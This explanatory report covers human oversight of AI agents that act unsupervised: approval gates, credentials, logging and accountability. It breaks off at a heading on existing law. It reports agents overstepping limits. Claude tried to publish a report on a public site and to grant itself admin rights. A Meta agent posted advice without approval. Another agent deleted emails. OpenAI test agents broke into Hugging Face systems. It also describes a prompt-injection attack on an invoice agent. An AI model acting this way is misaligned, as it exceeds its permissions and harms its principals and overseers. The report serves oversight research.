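# Human oversight requirements for AI agents that act without supervision

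## The basic terms of agents, permissions and oversight

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside the model. The model is usually a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. Companies sell agents that answer customers, edit business records, write and run code, and fill in forms or place orders on websites. Many of these agents can work while nobody is watching, and some start without anyone asking for the particular action. Human oversight means the ways people monitor, check, interrupt or overrule such software. An oversight requirement is a rule, in law or in an organisation's policy, that certain actions must wait for a person or stay under a person's control.

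### Agents, chatbots and fixed automation

The definition of an agent is unsettled. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement to the 1970s and compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, emphasizes control of the process, with the model directing its own steps and tool use. Regulators differ as well. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), a survey of terms for the French data protection authority, notes that the European Commission's definition covers agents without a language model, while the Spanish data protection authority's definition requires one. The phrase "agentic AI" often serves as a synonym, although the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* applies it to several coordinated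 agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. The elements that matter for oversight are the two that most of these definitions share, some autonomy and some effect on the agent's surroundings.

A plain chatbot only returns text, so if the text is wrong or dangerous, the harm usually comes through a person who acts on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, gives the example of malicious code: a chatbot's user has to deploy the code, whereas an agent can attack a website directly. A single product can now be both chatbot and agent. ChatGPT was only a language model at its release in November 2022, but it gained web browsing in 2023 and a standard way of connecting to outside applications in June 2025 (Darous). The *Index* warns that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

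Older automation acts, as an agent does, but it does not choose its actions. The common office form is robotic process automation, software that imitates a person's clicks and typing to carry out rule-based work. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places such bots and AI agents on a continuum, according to how much of a task the software decides while running and how much its designer decided beforehand. The designer of a rule-based bot can specify in advance everything it will do. The bot does the same thing every time and tends to break when a screen layout changes.

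*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that someone has to judge an agent's conduct while it runs. Developers make agents flexible so that users need not spell out each step, which means that no test before release can cover every sequence of actions. The argument is sound for agents that are free to choose their own steps, but many business systems have less freedom. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, separates agents from workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and the model only fills in some of them. Most of the enterprise deployments behind *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* were workflows of this mixed kind, and the framework recommends the minimum autonomy that reliably gets the job done. An organisation that follows this advice also has less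 to supervise.

### Tool calls

A tool is a function that a program makes available to the model, such as searching a database, sending an email or making a payment. A tool call is the model's request that the program run that function. The developer writes a description of each tool, with its name and the inputs it needs, and the software around the model adds these descriptions to the text that the model receives. The model may then produce a request instead of an ordinary reply, using a set format to name a tool and give values for its inputs. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model, which produces either another request or a final answer. Anthropic describes most agents as simply language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop", often with a cap on the number of rounds. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, 20 support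 the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for connecting tools.

This mechanism matters for oversight because the model only sends a request, and another program moves the money or edits the record. Before the request is carried out, software can apply a rule or wait for a person. These checks are harder to apply when an agent operates a web browser through the same buttons a person would press. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, warns that such agents bypass the controls organisations have built around requests between programs.

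An agent's tools should also be distinguished from its degree of freedom. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools, treats tools as determining which actions an agent can take, and the system's configuration as determining how far it can act without direction. The same model with the same payment tool can pay immediately or wait for a signature, depending on a setting the organisation controls. The number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor measure of how closely anyone supervises it.

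### Copilots and workflow bots

A copilot is an agent built into the software a person works in, and it usually acts within that person's session and permissions. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) describes it as assisting a human inside a task. For example, an employee asks a copilot to draft a reply to a customer, reads the draft and sends it. A workflow bot runs a business process in the background, usually with no user signed in. Microsoft documents agents that react to a new email, a new document or a change in a table without user input. Product names don't reliably distinguish the two, since Microsoft's tool for building such background agents is called Copilot Studio.

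People make decisions about a workflow bot when they configure it. On the enterprise platforms in the index by Staufer and colleagues, staff set the bot's triggers, permitted actions and safeguards on a visual canvas. Once the agent is live, an event can start it and it can finish its task without human involvement, a pattern the index records for six of its 30 agents. The person who configured the bot approved a type of case, perhaps months before the particular case arose.

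*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, uses the same division to define an agent, which either runs from end to end with no active user or acts for a user whose identity and intent accompany the work. South adds that a single agent can alternate between the two. "Copilot" and "workflow bot" are therefore best read as describing a particular run of the software, because the same assistant may draft emails for an employee in the afternoon and process a queue by itself overnight.

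### In the loop, on the loop, and the power to stop or reverse

The forms of human oversight are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the person does nothing.

With a **human in the loop**, an action takes effect only after a person approves it. The software component that enforces this, called an approval gate, halts the action until someone accepts or refuses it.

With a **human on the loop**, the agent acts alone while a person monitors it and can intervene. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead.

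People can have the **power to stop or reverse** an agent's actions even when nobody is monitoring it. Someone who learns of a problem an hour or a week later may still be able to shut the agent down or undo its work. Stopping an agent only prevents further actions. Whether anyone can reverse the earlier ones depends on what they changed. An administrator can restore an overwritten record from a backup but cannot withdraw an email that the recipient has read, and a payment may come back only if the bank or the payee cooperates.

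Common usage of "human in the loop" is looser. Mitchell and colleagues apply the phrase to any arrangement in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, and they trace the idea to several fields. In aviation, the human in the loop was an operator who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it was a person who had to authorise a consequential action. In machine learning, it was someone whose responses helped train the model. The strict meaning, that a person approves an action before it takes effect, is closest to the weapons usage. Because the phrase is used so broadly, a vendor could truthfully claim a human in the loop for a product whose users only rate its answers.

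Products on the market mix these forms. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found three agents for software developers that ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents that ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Of the 30 agents surveyed, five offered a "watch mode" for following critical actions live, and 20 documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Four had no documented stop option despite running autonomously, and on some enterprise platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. One of those four, HubSpot's Breeze, requires approval of actions by default, but its automatically triggered agents can run in the background without it. The survey relied on public documentation and did not test the products' behaviour, so some products may have controls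 that it missed, and some documented controls may work badly. Still, a buyer reading the same documentation would often be unable to tell who can stop which agents.

### A hypothetical example: 400 invoices a day

A hypothetical firm receives 400 supplier invoices a day, four of which are wrong or fraudulent. One might repeat an invoice the firm has already paid, and another might give a real supplier's name but a criminal's bank details. An agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and pays it. A finance manager may authorise payments up to €50,000.

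One example of an agent is a workflow bot that handles a firm's invoices. A run begins when an invoice arrives by email. The agent makes one tool call to open the document, and the model extracts the supplier, the amount and the due date. The agent makes a second tool call to search the firm's purchase orders and, if it finds a match, a third to the payment system. The first two calls only read data, while the third moves money. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, and also the principal, the party on whose behalf it acts. The developer that built the agent is a different company.

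Real guidance for this kind of agent calls for more caution than the hypothetical firm takes. A guide from the Coalition for Secure AI also uses an invoice agent as an example, but that agent mostly proposes payments and triggers only low-value ones by itself. One sample rule in the guide allows a payment if the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, the risk score is below 70 and the agent is acting for an accounts-payable analyst. The hypothetical firm has set no threshold and keeps no approved list. The guide also describes an attack in which hostile instructions reach an invoice agent with broad access, and the agent alters supplier records and starts fraudulent payments.

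### How an identity system treats an employee

Before the firm bought its agent, the finance manager approved invoices herself, and the firm's identity system was designed for people like her. An identity system establishes who is asking for something and what that person may do. According to *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards institute NIST, the core purpose of such a system is accountability.

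The manager signs in each morning with a password and a code from her phone. This is authentication, checking that someone is who she claims to be. The sign-in service then issues a token, a digitally signed and usually short-lived record that other systems use to check who is asking and what they may do. The signature lets the payment system confirm that the token came from the sign-in service and that nobody has altered it, so the manager doesn't have to re-enter her password in every program. Two widely used standards govern the exchange. OAuth specifies how systems create, protect and deliver authorization tokens, and OpenID Connect builds on it to convey who has signed in (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

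The manager opens an invoice for €12,000 and clicks "approve". The payment system then performs authorization, deciding whether an authenticated party may take a given action. The Coalition for Secure AI breaks this decision into four elements: the principal (here, the manager), the action (approval), the resource (the payment system) and a condition (the €50,000 limit). An invoice for €60,000 would fail the check even though her token is valid. Many organisations keep such rules in a policy engine, separate software that allows or refuses each action. The system also adds an entry to its log, a record of who did what, when, and whether the system allowed it. An auditor can find the entry months later and ask the manager about the payment.

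None of these records shows that the manager read the invoice. The firm infers that she did because she had signed in, was presumably at her desk, and clicked. South describes clicks, form submissions and menu selections as "a clear, auditable grant of intent", and in ordinary office work the inference is usually reasonable. It can still be wrong, because an employee can click without looking and, as NIST points out, some tokens work for anyone who gets hold of them. The Coalition for Secure AI sums up the older design as "authenticate once, trust for the session", which is tolerable when the person who signed in is sitting at the computer.

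Suppose the firm now gives the agent the manager's own credentials, a shortcut that NIST describes as common. At three in the morning, an invoice for €48,000 arrives with the details of a genuine order but a forged bank account number. The agent signs in as the manager, and authentication succeeds. Authorization also succeeds because the amount is under her limit, and this check covers only permission, not whether the invoice is genuine. The payment goes through, and the log records the finance manager as having approved it, although she was asleep.

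## How an agent comes to act without being asked

Nobody at the hypothetical firm asked for the €48,000 payment. An email arrived at three in the morning, and the agent had standing instructions to pay emailed invoices. Separating initiation, autonomy and authority helps explain what went wrong. Initiation is what starts an action, whether a person's request or something else. Autonomy is how many steps the agent carries out before a person checks them. Authority is what the agent may do, which at this firm includes paying up to €50,000.

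How an agent starts, how independently it works and what it is authorized to do can vary separately. A script that copies data between databases every night starts without being asked, yet the Coalition for Secure AI puts such scripts at the bottom of its six-level scale of autonomy because their steps are fixed. A programmer's coding agent may start only when asked and then work alone for an hour. Either could have authority to read a single folder or to delete a company's records. A firm whose agent makes payments when an email arrives could therefore keep the email trigger and cut the payment limit to €500, or keep the limit and have someone check each payment.

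People commonly use "autonomy" more loosely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses it informally for how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, which includes starting tasks on its own. The study treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model, the product's design and the user's habits, and this also applies to the narrower sense.

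### Five origins of an action

In the simplest case, an agent acts because someone tells it to, as when an employee asks it to draft a letter. Even then, the person rarely names every action the agent takes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The sessions contain about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine tool calls per prompt.

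A schedule can start an agent at a set time or interval. A person sets the schedule, but nobody decides to start each run. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of coding agents in companies, describes an agent that ran a check every ten minutes without producing any output.

An outside event can also start a run. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that in Copilot Studio, the event generates a bundle of data, called a trigger payload, which a connector passes to the agent. The agent follows its author's standing instructions and any instructions in the payload. In an example from Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*, a new row in a business database starts an agent that summarises a case, looks up the worker assigned to it and emails that worker the relevant documents. Email triggers carry a particular hazard because a stranger can write part of what the model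 reads if the payload includes the text of the message.

Fourth, an agent may act because another agent asks it to. Developers often have one agent, an orchestrator, divide up a job and pass the pieces to sub-agents. Baumann and colleagues found at least one such handover in 48% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An invoice agent might likewise ask a separate agent to score an invoice for fraud. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that organisations narrow permissions at each handover and limit the number of handovers in a chain, since the person who made the original request may never see the later requests.

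The remaining origin is the agent's own next step towards a broad goal, which is the hardest to foresee. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples from inside the company. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Each time, a person had asked for something, but not for the dangerous action, and an automated check blocked the attempt.

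Instructions, schedules, events and other agents' requests start runs, whereas an agent's own next step comes during a run. Anyone reading a log that records only how each run began would attribute the attempted publication to an employee's request to upload a report.

### One invoice from trigger to effect

The forged €48,000 invoice passes through seven steps between the email and the log. A person could stand at any of them.

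| Step | What happens | Where a person could stand |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The email arrives and starts a run | Staff decide in advance which senders can start a run, and at what hours |
| Material read | The agent opens the invoice and finds the genuine purchase order | A clerk compares the bank details with the supplier's record |
| Choice of tool | The model requests a payment of €48,000 | A reviewer reads the proposed payment |
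| Permission check | Software finds the amount under the €50,000 limit | An approval gate holds the payment until the manager accepts or refuses it |
| Credential used | The agent signs in to the payment system as the manager | The manager enters a fresh code for each payment |
| Payment | The money leaves the account | Someone cancels the order, if the bank has not yet carried it out |
| Log entry | The system records the manager as the approver | An auditor finds the payment and tries to recover the money |

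A person who steps in later in this sequence has more information to review but can do less about it. The natural place for an approval gate is just after the model requests the payment, when the supplier, amount and account number are all available and the money has not moved. In this case, the gate would help only if the manager could see that the account number differs from the one on file. A screen showing just the supplier's name and the amount would give her no reason to refuse.

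The order of the steps is simplified, because a well-designed system checks permission more than once. The Coalition for Secure AI wants checks at every handover and again at the final system. In its invoice example, the agent can read purchase orders but not change them. If the checking software in front of a highly capable agent fails, the coalition's guide requires the software to block requests, after which the agent either halts or reverts to human approval.

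The guide also calls for a log that names both the agent and the person it acted for, along with the decision, the reason and the version of the policy applied. Such an entry would have shown that the agent made the payment on the manager's authority, but someone still has to read it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what the agents did. Finance departments may well do better, since they have auditors, but the finding suggests that the final position in the table is often unfilled.

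### Whose permissions an agent uses, and who is present

If the finance manager handled invoices with a copilot, the agent would use the manager's authority while the manager was at the screen, well placed to notice a mistake. With a workflow bot, the person whose authority it uses is not at the screen, and its permissions depend on how its maker designed the product.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that every agent have its own permissions, separate from any rights it exercises for somebody else. Copilot Studio has worked differently. Microsoft states that event triggers can authenticate only with the credentials of the agent's author, and Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes a warning about this that appears before the author publishes the agent. According to a Microsoft training page, the agent takes all its actions "as you", even when other people are using it, and those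 people may be able to reach data through the author's account. The author of an agent that handles invoices, for example, could be someone in the IT department who built it a year ago and has never worked with invoices.

Microsoft has since planned to offer triggers that run on the credentials of the agent's end users instead, with a public preview due on 30 July 2026, according to a notice republished by itelio. Existing triggers would continue to work as before. The new triggers should bring an agent's permissions closer to those of the person whose work it does. That person would still be absent when the agent runs, and shared credentials would still make it harder to tell who is responsible for an action.

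### Default settings and automatic approval

A default setting that nobody at the deploying organisation chose often determines whether an agent waits for a person's approval. HiveMQ sells software that moves data between industrial machines and lets customers build agents that act on the data. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent executes every action immediately unless someone configures it to request approval.

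HiveMQ's customers can assign actions to three "lanes". In the autonomous lane, the agent acts without asking. In the supervised lane, it asks a person for approval, but by default it treats five minutes without an answer as approval and proceeds. The agent can therefore act while the operator is away and hasn't seen the request. Because the action goes ahead if the person does nothing, the supervised lane puts a human on the loop, with five minutes to object.

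The controlled lane is for serious actions, such as stopping a production line, and HiveMQ states in its documentation that these run only after explicit approval. However, it also gives "continue" as the general fallback for unanswered requests and tells customers to set "reject" for controlled actions. An administrator would be wise to set "reject" and then test what happens when nobody replies.

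The product can also use the model's confidence to determine whether an action needs approval. One sample configuration lets an action proceed without approval when the model's reported confidence is at least 95%, and sends it to a stricter lane otherwise. This may catch unclear cases, but it offers little protection against a forged invoice that looks ordinary.

For agents that run overnight, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call, restricting the trigger to staffed hours, or, only for actions that can tolerate running unapproved, letting the action proceed when the approval request expires. Restricting the trigger changes when the agent starts, which is useful where approval would otherwise be a formality. The hypothetical firm could have avoided its loss at three in the morning by starting payment runs at nine, if someone had then checked them.

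By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users who tired of this could turn off all the prompts with a setting that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a middle course between the two, partly because reviewers pay less attention as approval requests accumulate, a problem known as approval fatigue.

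In auto mode, an automated classifier separate from the agent checks each tool call. It is meant to block irreversible or destructive actions and actions that reach outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return the session to manual approval. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Users who had set a different default kept it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

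An employer can also make the choice for its staff. Garner Health, a customer that Anthropic cites, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Another, Nuro, runs research agents overnight, and engineers find finished code changes to review in the morning. Reviewing the code at the end is reasonable because it does nothing until someone accepts it. But the agent also runs commands overnight, and Wu and colleagues point out that a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving any trace in the code.

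### How long agents run and how often people intervene

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the natural starting point for measuring autonomy, because few other organizations can observe so much use. It drew on interactive Claude Code sessions, which the company could follow from beginning to end, and on 998,481 tool calls from software that customers had built on its models. The company could examine those calls only one at a time. For Claude Code, the study measured the length of a turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Two later datasets allow a rough comparison.

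| Source | Data | Median turn | Longest 0.1% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interactive Claude Code use, late 2025 to early 2026 | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at the January peak |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code records from companies, spring 2026; sample size not stated | 1 minute | Over 94 minutes, including idle time |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code sessions of open-source developers who agreed to share them, to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | Over 55 minutes |

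The medians are closer than they look, because Jellyfish's formula cannot return less than one minute. The figures for the longest turns are harder to compare. Jellyfish counted time when the agent was only waiting, including one run of more than three hours in which the agent was waiting for an automated build to finish. Anthropic's figure rose from under 25 minutes in October to nearly double that in January, then fell somewhat as the number of users grew. The data suggest that most turns last under a minute or so and about one in a thousand lasts most of an hour or longer. At the average rate, a developer who sends 50 prompts a day would have one of these long turns about once a month.

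Turn length measures how long an agent worked but not whether anyone was watching. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when needed. This interpretation is plausible but only partly supported, because people interrupt for many reasons. In 17% of the interruptions Anthropic classified, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had received enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks.

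By June 2026 automatic approval was widespread. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands through, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Anthropic published these figures to justify making automatic approval the default, and outsiders cannot check them. But because the figures predate that change, they are better evidence of what users choose than similar counts would be now.

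Two analyses of Claude Code conflict on whether it stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic's February study found that it does. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The populations and dates differ, and Baumann and colleagues studied early adopters working on public projects. Still, given this conflict, an organisation should not count on the agent to ask.

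Anthropic's other data source covers a wider range of uses. Of the tool calls from customers' software, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications. Anthropic checked them by hand and found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound, even with a very loose definition of "in the loop". Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of tool calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test the results more easily than in medicine or finance.

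In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers rated the autonomy they gave agents across 11 activities. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. The respondents, recruited mainly through social media and an online research panel, described their own habits and do not represent developers in general. If the pattern holds more widely, oversight at a company that leaves these settings to individual employees will vary more with the employee than with the kind of work.

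None of this research measures how often agents start work without a person prompting them. The Claude Code figures in Anthropic's study come from interactive sessions, Baumann and colleagues removed data that appeared to come from automated bots, and Jellyfish did not determine how each session began. Anthropic's tool-call data includes some unprompted runs, such as routine health checks on computer systems and automatic meeting reminders, which ranked among the most autonomous and least risky uses. Workflow bots in finance or personnel departments, which matter most for unprompted action, remain largely uncounted.

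### The Meta incident of March 2026

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent also posted an answer on the forum. The Information, citing internal messages and an incident report, reported that the engineer had not approved the post. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the employee who requested the answer should have seen it. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours Meta staff could access company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled".

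Someone directly instructed the agent to do the task, but it posted the answer without being asked. Its autonomy was slight, limited to this one unchecked action at the end of the task. It had the authority to post because its tools evidently let it write to the forum as well as read it. With read-only access, it would have had to leave its answer with the engineer.

Meta's spokesperson said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". But posting on a forum is an action, a tool call that changed what other employees could read, and it was the unsupervised step. The exposure happened when an employee followed the agent's advice. Biometric Update's *iProov warns of ‘accountability vacuum’ with rise of autonomous AI agents* finds oversight lacking at that point too. The employee already had the decision that an approval gate would have provided, but lacked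 a check on whether the advice was right.

Requiring approval before the agent posted would have closed the gap in its supervision, but might not have prevented the exposure. The engineer approving the post would have had to spot an error in plausible technical advice, and could easily have passed it on in good faith. The post was labeled as coming from a bot, and the employee's reply showed an awareness of this, according to the spokesperson, but the label did not prevent the incident. The spokesperson added that further checks by the engineer who acted on the advice would have done so. That is probably true, but the company built the agent and benefits from this explanation.

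A simpler failure had occurred at Meta a month earlier. An employee asked an agent from OpenClaw, an open-source platform, to sort through her inbox, and it deleted emails without permission. In this case the agent's own action caused the damage, so requiring her approval before each deletion would have given her the chance to stop it.

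## Who answers for what an agent does

The hypothetical firm's log lists the finance manager as the approver of the forged €48,000 invoice, although an agent paid it while she was asleep. Someone has to find out what happened, explain it to the supplier and the auditors, and absorb the loss. Attribution means establishing which agent or person performed an action. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain the action and bear its consequences. Liability is the part of that duty a court can enforce, by ordering compensation or imposing a penalty.

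### How one can hold while another fails

In the forged invoice case, the firm generally remains liable to the genuine supplier for the goods, even though the log points to the wrong party, because paying a criminal does not settle a debt to someone else. The debt is the same whether the criminal deceived a person or a program.

Even if the agent had its own account, and the log correctly showed that it made the payment at three in the morning under a standing instruction, accountability could still fail. The employee who wrote the instruction might have left, and the finance and IT departments might each believe that the other runs the agent. Nobody would then have the job of explaining why the agent could send money to an unfamiliar bank account.

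Accountability can also exist without liability. If an agent pays an invoice twice and the supplier returns the second payment the next day, nobody has a loss to recover in court. The finance director may still have to tell the board how it happened and change the agent's instructions. Better logging improves only attribution, so a firm that buys it still has to decide who must explain what the log contains.

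### When the agent uses a person's login

Letting an agent sign in as an employee is the simplest way to lose accountability. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) ranks this as the most pressing security threat from agents, above any new technical exploit, and compares it to giving another person your password.

Members of the foundation's working group reported two examples of logs recording an agent's actions as an employee's own. Private-equity firms have deployed AI assistants that sign in to document stores and email with a partner's credentials to help with due diligence before a merger or acquisition. Insurance companies have agents that decide claims while signed in as human adjusters.

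If an assistant opens or forwards a confidential file from the wrong deal, the record looks the same as if the partner had done it. In the insurance case, a customer who disputes a refusal may ask who made the decision, and the record names an adjuster who may never have seen the claim. The adjuster must then defend someone else's reasoning, or the insurer must admit that its record is false. Shared logins also let an employee who commits fraud blame the agent.

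According to the foundation, investigators cannot then determine whether the person or the agent was responsible, which creates an "accountability vacuum". This is somewhat overstated, because the agent's software may keep a separate record of its tool calls, which the hypothetical firm could match against the payment log. But another company may hold that record or may have deleted it, and someone would have to suspect the agent before looking for it.

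A shared login also weakens the firm's defences against ordinary thieves. Security software flags unusual behaviour on an account, such as hundreds of documents opened overnight, and is designed for accounts that each have one user with fairly steady habits. Once an agent uses the same account, such behaviour becomes normal.

The foundation's examples are members' reports without company names or numbers, so they show that the practice exists in regulated businesses but not how common it is. The foundation also develops identity standards and has an interest in their adoption. Its explanation for the practice is still believable. Identity teams report having days, not months, to give agents access to company systems, and using existing credentials is the quickest way to do it. The foundation's main recommendation is that agents have their own identities. "Checking which agent is acting and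 on whose authority" describes how to do this technically.

### When authority passes through several agents

Giving each agent its own identity does not help much if each system can identify only the agent immediately before it. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person to their own agent, then to a specialised agent, and finally to an agent that calls an outside service. The service may be able to identify only that last agent. Existing token formats do not cleanly record the person at the start or the agents in between.

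As agents pass messages to each other, they can lose what a message meant as well as information about identity. Suppose the invoice agent asks a fraud-scoring agent about the forged invoice, and the scoring agent asks a data company's agent to check the bank account. The data company's agent replies that the account is valid, meaning only that it exists. The scoring agent treats this as reassurance and returns a low risk score, so the invoice agent pays. Each agent did roughly what the previous one asked, but no person decided that the account's existence was enough to justify the payment.

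Agents can also accumulate powers that a firm would not give to one employee. The foundation gives the example of software that can impersonate two agents, one with access to email and the other with access to financial systems, and so has the powers of both. Finance departments usually prevent this among staff by having one person maintain supplier records and another release payments. An agent with access to both functions could change a supplier's bank account number and then pay into that account.

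A chain can also begin with a group. The foundation asks whose permissions apply when an agent serves a chat channel of twelve people with different levels of access. The OAuth standard is designed for a single owner granting access to a single program. If a junior employee in the channel asks the agent to pay a supplier, the firm needs to have already decided whether the finance manager's membership in the channel allows the agent to use her rights. Otherwise, the log could list all twelve people and still not show who authorised the payment.

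### When the approver could not have understood the action

Suppose the firm adds an approval gate, and the finance manager approves the forged invoice on a screen that leaves out the account number. The log now accurately records her approval. But disciplining her would not fix the fault, because whoever designed the screen gave her no way to detect the mistake.

She may lack time as well as information. Checking 400 invoices at one minute each would take her six hours and forty minutes a day. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports testimony about the same problem from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Painter told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents often do too much, too quickly, for humans to supervise in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

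Expertise matters too, since even an engineer might have approved the faulty advice in the Meta incident. It is reasonable to hold an approver accountable for a decision if they had the relevant facts, the time and skill to weigh them, and the power to refuse. If any of these was missing, the firm should first question whoever designed the approval process.

### When developer, deployer and user blame one another

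*It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, lists the parties that may be behind an agent's actions: the developer that trained the model, the vendor that made it into a product, the business that gave it credentials and a task, and the employee who started it, possibly without the IT or legal department knowing.

After the forged invoice, each party could give a true account that puts the blame on someone else. The developer might say that the model correctly extracted what was printed on the invoice. The vendor might show that its product includes an approval gate, which the firm left switched off. The firm might reply that it relied on the vendor's claims about fraud detection, and the finance manager might say that she never saw the payment. Blame can shift among them this way because each party controlled only one part of the process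 and can show that this part worked.

An outsider who loses money is in a worse position, because the companies giving these accounts also hold the evidence needed to choose between them. Within the firm, the remedy is to make one person answerable for whether payments are correct, in addition to the people responsible for the software, credentials and settings. Contracts and courts determine how responsibility is divided between companies.

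### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can justly answer for certain machine actions. Andreas Matthias made the classic case in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn. Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. People ordinarily hold the manufacturer or the operator of a machine responsible for what it does.
2. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if that person knew enough about the machine's behaviour and had enough control over it.
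3. A learning machine acts on patterns that nobody wrote down and that may change during use, so its manufacturer and operator sometimes cannot predict or control what it does.
4. In those cases, it is unfair to hold either of them responsible.
5. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
6. Some harms therefore have nobody who can fairly answer for them.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. His conclusion depends on the fifth step, an assumption that few people in the current debate about agents would reject.

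The third step holds for today's agents with a small change. Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while they work, but developers usually finish training a language model before customers use it. An agent is still hard to predict, because no test before release can cover everything it might do.

The argument depends on the second step, and on how much a person must foresee. The hypothetical firm could not have predicted that this invoice would arrive on this night, but it could easily have predicted forged invoices, since it receives wrong or fraudulent ones every day. Similarly, a dog's owner may know that the animal bites without knowing whom it will bite next. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, most of the gap closes, because the firm chose to let an unpredictable program make payments.

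The remaining harms are those that nobody had reason to expect, and these become rarer as incidents accumulate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI attributes the behaviour to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Since that attack, no developer can claim that such behaviour is unimaginable.

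The second step is also more convincing about blame than about other kinds of responsibility. It would be unfair to blame someone for an accident that no care could have prevented, but it isn't obviously unfair to require a business that profits from a machine to explain the accident and pay for the damage. The business could still have those duties even if Matthias is right about blame.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M. C. Elish describes the error of blaming the nearest human operator for a failure over which that person had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disconnected in bad weather and left a confused crew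 to fly the aircraft by hand.

Elish's case studies can show that the pattern occurs, but not how often. The finance manager's case fits it closely, whether the agent used her login or she approved the payment from an uninformative screen. When responsibility is unclear among the companies that designed and configured a system, they can all conveniently blame a named approver. A rule that a person must approve each action can therefore make accountability worse if the firm records the person's name without giving them real control.

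### The reply from existing law

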